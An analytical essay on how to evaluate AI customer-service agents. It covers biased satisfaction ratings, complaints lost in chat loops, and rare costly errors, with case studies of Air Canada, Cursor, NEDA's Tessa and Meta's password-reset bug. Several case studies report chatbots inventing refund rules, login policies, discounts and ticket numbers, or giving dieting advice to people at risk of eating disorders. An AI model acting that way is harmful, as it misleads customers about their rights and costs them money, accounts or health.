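Some of AI agents' low scores may reflect what customers think of AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* reports that people rated chatbots 8.5% lower than humans for exactly the same service, because they saw the chatbots as a way to cut costs. Emphasising what the chatbot did better, such as faster or error-free service, raised evaluations by 37.2%. This suggests that a firm could raise its satisfaction scores by rewriting the chatbot's introduction, without improving its answers.

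Zhang and Narayandas found that after a chatbot had failed customers, some suspected that a human worker who replied very quickly was another bot. In those chats, slower replies improved customers' mood.

An 8.5% penalty on Taobao's average of 3.57 would be about 0.3 points. That could account for most of the 0.41-point fall on chats eligible for AI, but only about a third of the 0.858-point fall on chats the AI agent finished alone. Wharton's 8.5% figure comes from other settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, dislike of AI probably isn't the only reason customers rated the AI-only chats so low.

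This possible prejudice supports critics of the satisfaction score, but it can also be used to defend AI agents with low scores. Customers whose chats Taobao's AI agent finished alone contacted support again no more often than others. If their problems were solved, a firm might accept a lower rating in return for a cheaper service. But customers who dislike the service enough may shop elsewhere, and neither the rating nor the repeat contact rate would show this.

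Satisfaction scores are useful despite their faults. They cost almost nothing to collect and arrive within minutes. A firm that has asked the same question in the same way for years can also learn from changes in the score, even if the score itself is inaccurate, as long as the same sorts of customers keep answering. Introducing an AI agent may change which sorts of customers answer, which would make the comparison weakest in the months when managers rely on it most.

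Only 17% of customers gave a rating, but ratings were the only measure of quality that clearly changed on Taobao's AI-eligible chats. A manager who dismissed them because of the low response rate would have missed the best warning available.

The warning would be easier to interpret if a firm also asked customers how well the company had solved their issue. The longer survey in Hong and Potteiger's data asked this separately from an overall rating. With both answers, a firm can start to distinguish customers who dislike being served by software from customers it has failed to help.

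## Complaints that are never made or never recorded

Of the 60,000 customers the invented firm's AI agent dealt with, 9,000 gave up without getting help. Many probably wanted something small, such as a delivery date. Others had a complaint, because the firm owed them money or had let them down in a way it needed to know about. Complaint suppression is any process, intended or not, that keeps dissatisfied customers from lodging a complaint or having it recorded. It makes AI agents hard to judge, because the number of complaints falls both when the software prevents problems and when it loses track of them.

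### From a grievance to a statistic

In an invented example, Ana's electricity bill is too high for the third month running because the company has misread her meter. Before her complaint appears in the company's figures, she has to contact the company and make the problem understood, someone has to recognise it as a complaint, and the case has to stay open until she gets an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, she can go to a regulator or an ombudsman, an independent body that rules on disputes.

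| Step | How an AI channel can lose the complaint | What the company's figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in touch | The only visible route is a chat window, and Ana doesn't expect it to help | Nothing |
| Getting the problem across | The AI agent keeps sending the same article about meters and never offers a person | A contained contact |
| Recognition | Ana asks how to correct a reading, and the agent tells her | A resolved question about meter readings |
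| Staying open | Ana stops replying, and the system closes the case | An assumed resolution |
| Going to an outside body | Ana has no reference number or written refusal to show the ombudsman | Nothing |

The company's own count is the product of the first four steps:

*recorded complaints = grievances × share who get in touch × share who get through × share recognised × share kept open*

If 80% of grievances get through each of four steps, the company records 41 out of every 100. If a new AI channel lowers the share to 70% at each step, the company records 24. Recorded complaints fall by two fifths, even though the company sends out just as many wrong bills.

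The recognition step is easy to overlook because the conversation seems to go well. The AI agent correctly explains how to send a new reading, and a second model checking the transcript would probably mark the question as answered. But the company never learns that it has misread the same meter three times.

Human staff lose complaints too. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), a Spanish law on customer service, opens by describing customers who call the same company repeatedly, get conflicting answers from staff who sometimes have no specific training, and receive no reference number. In September 2025 the Australian bank ANZ admitted that it had failed to respond to hundreds of customers' financial hardship notices, in some cases for more than two years.

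With an AI agent, a firm could record more of these complaints. The agent can issue a reference number in every conversation, and a program can search every transcript for signs of a complaint, which no supervisor has time to do. But the firm has to want to find complaints, even though each one makes its figures look worse.

When a firm loses complaints, its own count falls, but the ombudsman's may rise. According to the Spanish law's preamble, many of the complaints that reach public consumer offices would never have arrived if firms' own customer service had worked better. Anyone checking a firm's claim of fewer complaints should therefore look at both the firm's count and the ombudsman's, though neither includes customers who give up altogether.

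### How hassle can pay

A firm may have little reason to stop losing these complaints. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a service department with two levels. Workers on the first level can pay compensation only up to a limit. A customer who wants more has to escalate the claim to someone like a manager, which takes time and patience. Dukes and Zhu argue that the tiers impose this burden, which they call a hassle cost, on customers who seek larger payments.

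An earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), examines which structure pays out least while still honouring legitimate complaints, and finds that it has several tiers with little authority at the bottom. The condition about legitimate complaints gives customers limited protection, because a firm can honour every complaint that reaches a manager and still pay little if few get that far.

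A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. A customer whose claim is worth *x* can get at most *c* from the first tier, and escalating costs the customer *h* in hassle. The customer escalates only if

*x − c > h*

Suppose that the first tier can pay up to $10, that escalating feels like losing $25, and that 1,000 customers have valid claims.

| Value of the claim | Customers | Gain from escalating | What the customer does | Firm pays with no limit | Firm pays with tiers |
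|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 400 | $0 | Takes $10 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $30 | 400 | $20 | Settles for $10 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| $100 | 200 | $90 | Escalates and gets $100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | | $36,000 | $28,000 |

The tiers save the firm $8,000, all of it from customers with medium-sized claims. The 200 customers who escalate also put up with a combined $5,000 worth of hassle, which benefits nobody. The Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* notes that a firm that discourages claims also avoids the cost of hiring people who might be able to solve the problem.

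There is a reasonable case for some hassle. The tiers discourage fraud, because a customer who invents a $30 claim also has to decide whether another $20 is worth the trouble. Paying a manager to examine every small claim would cost more than many of the claims are worth. But the rule treats honest and false $30 claims the same way.

Dukes and Zhu wrote about call centres staffed by people, where hassle is expensive for the firm as well as the customer. At the invented firm's rate of 75 cents a minute, ten unproductive minutes with a support worker cost it $7.50. With an AI agent, they cost almost nothing, and may cost nothing if the contract charges per resolution. The firm can therefore afford to impose much more hassle. If *h* rose from $25 to $95, the customers with $100 claims would also settle for $10, and the firm would pay out only $10,000.

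Software also makes it cheaper to do the opposite. A firm could let an AI agent that checks order and payment records in seconds refund $30 on the spot. The firm would pay out the $8,000 it had been keeping, but it would save staff time on these disputes and might keep more customers. The payment limit a firm gives its AI agent is therefore a better guide to the firm's intentions than the agent's politeness.

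### When it stops paying

The example leaves out what short-changed customers do next. If a share *q* of them leave because of how the firm treated them, and each would have brought in a future profit of *m*, then settling a claim cheaply pays only if

*x − c > q × m*

The firm keeps $20 from each customer with a $30 claim. If a customer is worth $200 in future profit, the policy loses money once more than 10% of these customers leave over it. Obstruction is therefore most profitable where customers have nowhere else to go or weren't going to buy again. A subscription business with several competitors has more to lose.

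The example also assumes that customers know what the firm owes them and that escalating would get it. Someone who doesn't know that a manager can pay more may give up on a $100 claim as readily as on a $30 one. In reality, hassle also burdens some people more than others. A parent working two jobs may drop a large, honest claim while a cheat with free afternoons persists, so the tiers would screen out the wrong customers. Customers may also start using their own software to wait in queues and repeat requests, which would bring *h* close to zero and remove the firm's advantage.

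Dukes and Zhu's result is mathematical and doesn't show how many firms behave this way. According to the Star Tribune, they relied on anecdotes and published accounts and did not measure customer service across industries themselves. Their article for general readers, *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?* (2019), claims that some companies deliberately make complaining difficult in the hope that callers will give up. It also reports that a third of complaining customers have to call at least twice, which could result from deliberate obstruction or ordinary incompetence.

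### Customers who leave instead

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what dissatisfied customers do. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers learn from either that something is wrong, but exit doesn't show them what the problem is, as a complaint usually does. Loyalty matters because it keeps customers around long enough to complain.

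If complaining becomes harder, some customers who would have complained will leave instead. Suppose a firm lets down 1,000 customers a month. At first, 300 complain, 100 leave without complaining and 600 put up with it. After the firm introduces an AI agent, 150 complain, 250 leave and 600 still put up with it. The complaints report shows half as many complaints, while the lost sales appear months later in a sales report that the head of customer service may never see.

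Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave when a better alternative exists. They would have been the most persistent complainers, so the firm loses its best source of information along with their business. He thought a complacent monopoly might even welcome some competition, because rivals would take away its most troublesome customers.

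The invented firm's corrected saving is $84,000 a month. If each customer is worth $200 in future profit, losing 420 customers who would otherwise have stayed would cancel that saving. Those 420 are fewer than one in twenty of the 9,000 who gave up.

### Accident or design

A customer stuck in a loop can't tell whether the firm intended it. Most of the failures in Ana's case have innocent explanations. For example, a designer moves the phone number to the bottom of the help page to keep the page tidy, or a team builds the AI agent to answer questions but never teaches it to recognize complaints.

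The clearest evidence that a firm meant to obstruct customers would come from its own experiments. Many firms test changes to their websites and chat windows on a sample of customers before adopting them. If a firm saw that hiding the phone number reduced refunds as well as calls, and adopted the change to reduce refunds, it obstructed customers on purpose. Emails and project plans would also be evidence of intent. Outsiders rarely see these records without a court case or a regulator's demand.

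Outsiders can compare how the firm treats different customers, however. A firm whose chat window connects a buyer with a salesperson in seconds clearly has the technology to do the same for a customer with a complaint. Accidental failures should be worst for customers with complicated questions. If customers with simple requests that cost the firm money, such as cancellations and refunds, fare worse than customers with complicated requests that don't, the failures are more likely to be deliberate.

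A manager who never planned to lose complaints may notice that the refund budget is shrinking and decide not to ask why. This is probably more common than a deliberate scheme, since it requires no meeting and leaves no document. The firm's response when someone points out the fault can help show whether it already knew. A firm that really didn't know has little reason to leave the fault in place once told, unless fixing it is very expensive.

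The motive for leaving out complaints may matter to a court deciding on a penalty, but a firm trying to judge its own AI agent needs to count the missing complaints either way.

### What happened when phone systems changed

*Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023; not the team that studied Taobao) reports a field experiment at a large telecommunications company. The company replaced a traditional phone menu, where callers press a number for each option, with an AI system that responded to speech. For a while, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often. Complaints fell and stayed lower.

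Complaints fell among both new and experienced callers when requests were simple, but for complex requests the improvement depended on callers having used the system before. When the software failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for a person and more complained.

Complaints could have fallen because longer conversations with a machine left callers too worn down to complain. The speech failures are some evidence against this, because customers still complained when the system plainly failed them. But callers notice at once when a machine mishears them, while a fluent wrong answer, which newer AI agents can give, may not lead to a complaint until much later, if ever.

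The AI system replaced a phone menu, which most people dislike, and callers could still reach a support worker by asking. The drop in complaints therefore doesn't imply that complaints would fall if software replaced the workers, but it is evidence against the idea that automation always increases complaints.

Li and Liu (2021), in *Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?*, found that voice AI at another telecommunications company made the average call longer and had no significant effect on the number of calls a day. Calls should have fallen if the system had driven many customers away, and risen if it had left many problems unsolved. The lack of a significant change is mildly reassuring, though the two effects could have cancelled out.

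### Bank chatbots

Evidence from American banks is less favourable, though it measures something different. In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*. In its announcement, the CFPB reported numerous complaints from customers trying to get a straightforward answer or raise a dispute. According to the law firm Katten's *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?*, the regulator wanted banks to avoid "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful text and never lets the customer reach a person, and to ensure that their chatbots recognise when a customer is exercising a legal right.

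Recognizing complaints matters especially in banking because a customer's words can set a legal deadline. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, when a customer reports an error, even by phone, the bank must investigate, normally within ten business days. A customer who types "I never made this payment" to a chatbot may have reported an error. If the chatbot replies with an article on how to read a statement, the bank may be legally required to investigate an error it has not recorded.

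The complaints to the CFPB can't show how common such failures are. Katten cites the report's estimate that 98 million Americans, or 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, so even a very low failure rate would produce many complaints. But the regulator heard only from customers who knew where to complain and took the trouble, so its files must leave out many others. The chatbots of 2023 were also mostly much simpler than the AI agents that firms use now.

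The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says chatbots can handle large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. It also warns of "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies that does most harm to people with urgent or sensitive problems, such as a disputed debt or a health matter. Losing a complaint can also seriously harm these customers.

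### Rules on reaching a person

Several governments now require firms to let customers reach a person. These rules differ in ways that affect how far a firm can cut its staff.

Spain's law applies to all firms that provide basic services such as energy, water and transport, and to other consumer businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in yearly turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Firms can't use automated answers as their only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask a bot for a person at any point in the conversation, and firms must meet 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. Firms also can't cut a customer off because the wait has been long. The adaptation period ends on December 28, 2026 (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

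California's AB 1609 is less strict. The governor signed it on September 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the firm must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. The law also bars bots from posing as people.

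The law has wide exceptions, including services with a free version, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and credit reporting agencies. Firms meet the good-faith test if they use commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Only public prosecutors can sue, for up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A firm that strands 100 customers could owe up to $995,000 if courts treat each customer as a separate violation. If they treat a faulty phone system as one violation, the penalty is trivial for a firm of this size.

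According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, a union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, and bankers' and technology associations opposed it. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft, arguing that the rules would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse (CalChamber, 2026). The point about stress is fair if firms try to meet the deadline without hiring anyone.

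The time limits in effect set a minimum for β, the margin of staff above the average workload in the planner's formula from earlier. A firm that plans to replace staff can no longer choose a very low β and accept long waits. Spain's three-minute limit requires a much higher β than California's 15-minute limit, which a firm can avoid altogether by booking a call for the next day.

The European Union has a narrower right to human help, which covers financial services sold at a distance. It comes from a directive adopted in 2023, which Ireland signed into national law on July 3, 2026. The Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) described it as a right for people shopping by phone, but Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, spoke of financial products and services. The right applies mainly before the customer signs, and afterwards only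 in justified cases, so it helps a person choosing an insurance policy more than a person disputing a claim.

A broader EU law may follow. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments haven't taken positions on it, so it doesn't bind any firm yet.

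### Rules on recording complaints

A right to reach a person helps only customers who ask for one, so it does nothing for Ana, who got a polite answer and never asked. Whether her case is recorded depends on what counts as a complaint and on who has to write it down.

Spain's definition would cover her, because it treats any statement to customer service that a product or service was defective as a complaint, whatever the firm calls it. The firm must give her a reference number, and a dated receipt if she asks for one. It must answer every point she raises, give reasons if it refuses, and not close the case merely because its own deadline has passed. It must reply to billing disputes within five days. Firms also can't send a satisfaction survey before they have resolved the case, which prevents some of the premature top ratings that make satisfaction scores misleading.

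The law does let firms count a customer's silence as success in one situation. If a complaint is incomplete, the firm must give the customer at least ten working days to supply what is missing. If the customer doesn't, the case counts as resolved. The firm has to prove that it warned the customer, which a vendor doesn't have to do before recording an assumed resolution.

Each year an accredited auditor must check the firm's published service figures, which must be accurate to within 5%. Banks are exempt because they have their own supervisors. An auditor who starts from the firm's list of complaints will find errors in response times but not complaints that never reached the list. To find those, the auditor would have to read a sample of ordinary conversations, including ones the AI agent marked as resolved.

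Britain and Australia have defined complaints broadly in finance for years. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority counts any expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, spoken or written and justified or not, if the customer alleges a loss, distress or inconvenience. The Australian regulator counts any expression of dissatisfaction where the customer expects a response, even if only implicitly. Customers don't have to use the word "complaint" in either country, so a financial firm whose AI agent records a complaint only when the customer uses that word will miss some of the complaints it has to record.

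California's new law has no such rule. Earlier versions would have made firms run a process for complaints from customers who couldn't reach a person, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed, along with an original deadline of five minutes. The state will be able to fine a firm whose customers can't reach a person, but the firm doesn't have to count those customers.

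## Rare errors with large costs

Most failures in customer service are small and frequent, such as a useless answer about a parcel. Others are rare but serious. An AI agent might promise a refund that the firm doesn't offer, hand an account to a thief, or give dangerous advice to someone who is ill. These errors barely change the figures on a manager's scorecard. As a safeguard, a supervisor usually reads a sample of conversations, but a sample small enough for one person to read will usually miss them.

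### What 500 reviews can find

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and that a firm reviews 500 at random each month. The chance that a month's sample contains at least one of the bad conversations is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 4.9%*

The invented firm's AI agent handles 60,000 contacts a month, so it would make six of these rare, costly errors each month. Reviewers would find one about every 20 months, or about one in 120.

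A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* reviews turn up nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. Statisticians usually treat any rate above that point as implausible, which gives them the rule of three:

*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean reviews*

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible error rate | Severe errors this allows in 60,000 contacts |
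|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 360 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 6 |

Completing 30,000 reviews at 500 a month would take five years, and the vendor would have changed the AI agent many times by then. Doing them all in one month, at four minutes each and 75 cents a minute, would cost $90,000, more than the firm's corrected saving of $84,000. If reviewers spot only half of the errors, the firm needs twice as many clean reviews to reach the same conclusion. Focusing the reviews on risky subjects, such as refunds and account access, makes each one more useful.

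These errors are even harder to detect in averages than in samples. If all six customers gave the lowest rating instead of a typical 4.4, the average of the firm's 10,050 monthly ratings would drop by 0.002 points, and most of the six wouldn't answer the survey. But if each error costs $20,000, a rate of one in 10,000 adds $2 to the average cost of a contact, twice what the vendor charges.

### One mistake, many customers

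The rule of three assumes that errors in different conversations are independent. That is roughly true when a tired support worker opens the wrong account, but often false for an AI agent, because it uses the same software, instructions and help articles in every conversation. If it gets a refund rule wrong for one customer, it may well get it wrong for everyone who asks.

Two hypothetical AI agents both average six severe errors a month. One makes about six every month. The other can go years without one, but each month it has a 1% chance of adopting a false rule and repeating it to all 600 customers who ask about that subject. At $20,000 an error, the first agent's errors cost $120,000 a month. The second agent's errors cost nothing in most months, but $12 million in a month when it adopts a false rule, which is more than the firm's former yearly support budget of $7.2 million. A year-long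 trial of the second agent would have an 89% chance of showing no severe errors, even if the firm read every conversation.

The general formula for how much the monthly count varies, when errors are rare, is

*standard deviation ≈ √(n × p × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))*

*n* is the number of contacts, *p* is the error rate, and ρ is the correlation between errors in any two contacts. With 60,000 contacts and an error rate of one in 10,000, the standard deviation is about 2.4 errors if ρ is zero and about 19 errors if ρ is only 0.001.

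Support workers can all make the same mistake too, such as when a manager circulates a wrong memo. But on a team of 100, some will remember the old rule or ask a colleague. If only one worker has misunderstood the rule, that worker will mislead about six of the 600 customers.

Repeated errors have one advantage, which is that they are easy to find while they are happening. In the bad month, 1% of the AI agent's 60,000 conversations would contain the false rule, and a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include at least one. A single correction would then fix all future conversations, whereas retraining 100 people takes weeks. So the total loss depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices:

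*loss = customers affected per day × days until the firm notices × cost of each*

About 20 customers a day would hear the false rule. A firm that noticed after two days would lose $800,000, and one that took a month would lose the full $12 million.

Errors can be hard to notice. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary false output, such as a wrong number, from a confabulation, where software without an answer produces something that sounds like a real policy. A reviewer who doesn't know the policy by heart may not notice the error.

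### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

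Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on November 17. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails over the winter, and on February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

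This chat would have looked like a success on a scorecard. The chatbot gave a clear answer, no employee had to take over, and a model checking the transcript would probably have approved it. Moffatt might well have given it a top rating, because the refusal came later. Even the refund application, six days after the chat, would have looked like a customer following instructions.

The number of other passengers who received the same advice isn't public. Few people would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so many others could easily have been affected. If 600 passengers had each been owed the C$650.88 that Moffatt won in damages, the advice would have cost the airline about C$390,000.

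Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Given the date, it may not have used a language model. If the answer was prewritten, everyone who asked the question would have received the same wrong reply.

### Who answers for what an AI agent tells customers

Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the firm owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.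 The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision has limits. The American Bar Association's Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step, because earlier law already held people responsible for their preprogrammed tools. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never supplied the relevant text, so a firm with clear terms and a stronger defense might do better.

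On June 9, 2026, a Munich court also held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The case was about publishing, not customer service, but it suggests that a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window may not protect a firm from liability.

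An AI agent can also make an expensive promise. The law journal article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, the doctrine that a firm can be bound by someone who reasonably seems to be acting for it. In its example, a British shop's chat assistant reportedly made up an 80% discount, and the customer placed an order of more than £8,000. The details are uncertain because the example comes from an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026.

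For a firm estimating its losses, the legal position mostly means counting the AI agent's false statements as its own. The award in a single case will usually be small, so the firm's exposure depends on how many customers heard the same false statement.

### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. They wrote to support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new policy. According to eWeek, the reply described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

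There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI agent. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread among developers and that some users said they were cancelling. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he later said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The logouts came from a bug that appeared on slow connections.

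Anysphere's support figures could have looked excellent that week, because each customer got a quick reply with a plausible reason, and anyone who believed it had no cause to write again. Cancellations would show up in subscription numbers instead, but nobody has published a figure for them, so the size of the loss is unknown. The invented policy also made bug reports look like questions about the rules that the AI agent had answered. Without the public complaints, the engineers might have taken longer to learn of the bug.

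Customers exposed this error quickly because they compared notes on forums, which developers do more than most people. Customers of an electricity company or an insurer would each have received the same false policy alone, with no easy way to find out it was false.

### Tessa's diet advice

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, on its website. In spring 2023 the charity decided to close its helpline. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that the helpline had served nearly 70,000 people the year before. NEDA later denied that Tessa was a replacement, but its chief executive, Liz Thompson, had told helpline volunteers in March that the charity would move towards "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa", as quoted in Michigan Public's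 *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. It suggested she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. That is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell posted about it, and NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after receiving her screenshots.

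The people in charge of Tessa reported good overall results. Thompson told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the chatbot had had "incredibly positive outcomes" in testing and in a year of use. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, which ran it, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that in most cases it "performed really well". Both statements could be true even if the chatbot sometimes endangered its users.

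Thompson also told Gizmodo (*Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*) that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before anyone at NEDA saw such advice. Even if someone had checked all 2,500 conversations and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harmful advice at about one in 830. At that rate, 84 of 70,000 people a year would receive harmful advice. But in October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over crisps, and Rauws described a further incident early in 2023.

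The earlier testing covered a version of the chatbot that could only choose from answers that experts had written. Gizmodo reports that researchers reviewed more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users of that version. During 2022, Cass added a feature that generated new answers, so the review was no longer evidence about the chatbot on the website. Rauws said the contract allowed the change, and Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it.

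The problem came to light only after news articles linked Tessa to the helpline's closure. Visitors repeatedly asked it about weight loss, and several got diet advice. They knew what to look for, and their questions revealed more in a few days than ordinary use had in a year.

### Instagram's password resets

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from Meta, because the company had to report it to state governments. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) promoted a new AI support assistant that could respond in under five seconds, and said that most people who had given feedback reported a positive experience. In March, Meta (2026) rolled the assistant out widely and promised help with account problems "from start to finish".

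One job of Meta's software was to help people who were locked out of Instagram by emailing them a password reset link on request. The system was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account, but a bug skipped that check, so strangers could request a link for someone else's account and receive it at their own address. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

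The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on May 31. The figure is an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). It works out at an average of up to 460 accounts a day. Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the breach.

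Each theft would have looked like a success on a support dashboard, because the thief asked for a link, received it in seconds, needed no support worker and had no reason to return. The thief would have been satisfied with the service, and the victim took no part in the conversation. Reading the transcript might not have revealed the theft either, since a reviewer would also have needed the account record to see that the addresses didn't match.

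Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the AI-assisted tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. That may be a fair defence of the AI, and someone counting the language model's wrong answers might have found none. But a firm that replaces staff with AI relies on the whole system, including the code that carries out requests, so losses from that code belong in the calculation.

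Smaller failures of this sort are harder to count. According to CX Foundation (2026), Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer a made-up ticket number in April 2026. A customer who receives a made-up number thinks the firm has recorded the complaint, so they wait.

### How often people make the same errors

None of these cases shows that people would have done better. Thieves also trick support workers into handing over accounts. Before Meta launched its assistant, 41 state attorneys general had written to the company about stolen accounts and its poor response to victims. They refused "to operate as the customer service representatives of your company", according to *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better*. But a support worker can be fooled only a few dozen times a day, while the software sent links to everyone who asked.

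People also fail on a large scale, as when ANZ left hardship notices unanswered. Even careful people make small mistakes. The Moffatt decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in what the first flight should have cost, which together made the award C$20 too low.

What matters for the decision to replace staff is the AI agent's excess rate, meaning how much more often it makes severe errors than support workers do on the same kind of contact:

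*cost of excess errors = contacts × (AI agent's rate − support workers' rate) × cost of an error*

Replacing staff with AI can reduce severe errors. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and a firm can program an identity check so that nobody skips it on a busy evening. An agent that makes severe errors in one contact in 10,000 is an improvement if the staff made them in one in 5,000.

News stories don't show how often chatbots or human staff make costly errors. They are also a biased sample, because a journalist is much more likely to write about a chatbot that invents a policy than about a support worker who misremembers one, even though the customer may lose the same amount of money.

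A firm can estimate the human error rate by listing its compensation payments, legal claims, fraud cases and reversed refunds from the last year before automation, and tracing each one to the contact that caused it. The invented firm handled 1.2 million contacts a year, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 120 cases. That is enough to measure, and far more than a supervisor would find by reading 500 conversations a month.

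The comparison has to cover similar contacts. If the AI agent takes only the simple ones, where staff seldom did much damage, comparing it with the human rate for all contacts will make it look safer than it is. The method also finds only errors that somebody reported, so it will probably miss more of the AI agent's errors if the agent makes complaining harder.

Detecting an increase in severe errors also takes time. Suppose a firm handles 60,000 simple contacts a month, and that staff made six severe errors a month while the AI agent makes 12. After one month the difference is six, but chance alone typically moves it by about four, so the firm can't be confident that the AI agent is worse. After four months the difference is 24 and the usual variation is between eight and nine, so the firm can be fairly sure. By then the excess errors have cost $480,000. If the AI agent's errors come in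 clusters, the firm will need longer.

### The invented firm, with severe errors

Severe errors at $20,000 each can wipe out the invented firm's saving of $84,000 a month or increase it.

| Severe errors a month, compared with staff | Effect on costs | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fewer | −$60,000 | $144,000 |
| The same | $0 | $84,000 |
| 0.6 more, or one in 100,000 contacts | +$12,000 | $72,000 |
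| 6 more, or one in 10,000 contacts | +$120,000 | −$36,000 |

The saving disappears at 4.2 extra errors a month, or about one in 14,000 contacts. Even if 500 reviews find no errors, the finance director can't rule out a rate 85 times higher. The firm's usual quality checks therefore can't measure the most important number in the business case, and a vendor's 99.9% accuracy rate doesn't measure it either. That accuracy rate still allows 60 errors a month, and the finance director needs to know how many of them are the expensive kind.

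The $20,000 average cost of a severe error is as uncertain as the error rate, but the firm has more control over it. If the AI agent can refund no more than $30 without a support worker's approval, can't change the email address on an account, and can't offer discounts, most of its mistakes will cost little. Cutting the average cost of a severe error to $2,000 would save as much as making these errors ten times rarer, and the firm can set these limits before launch without reviewing any conversations.

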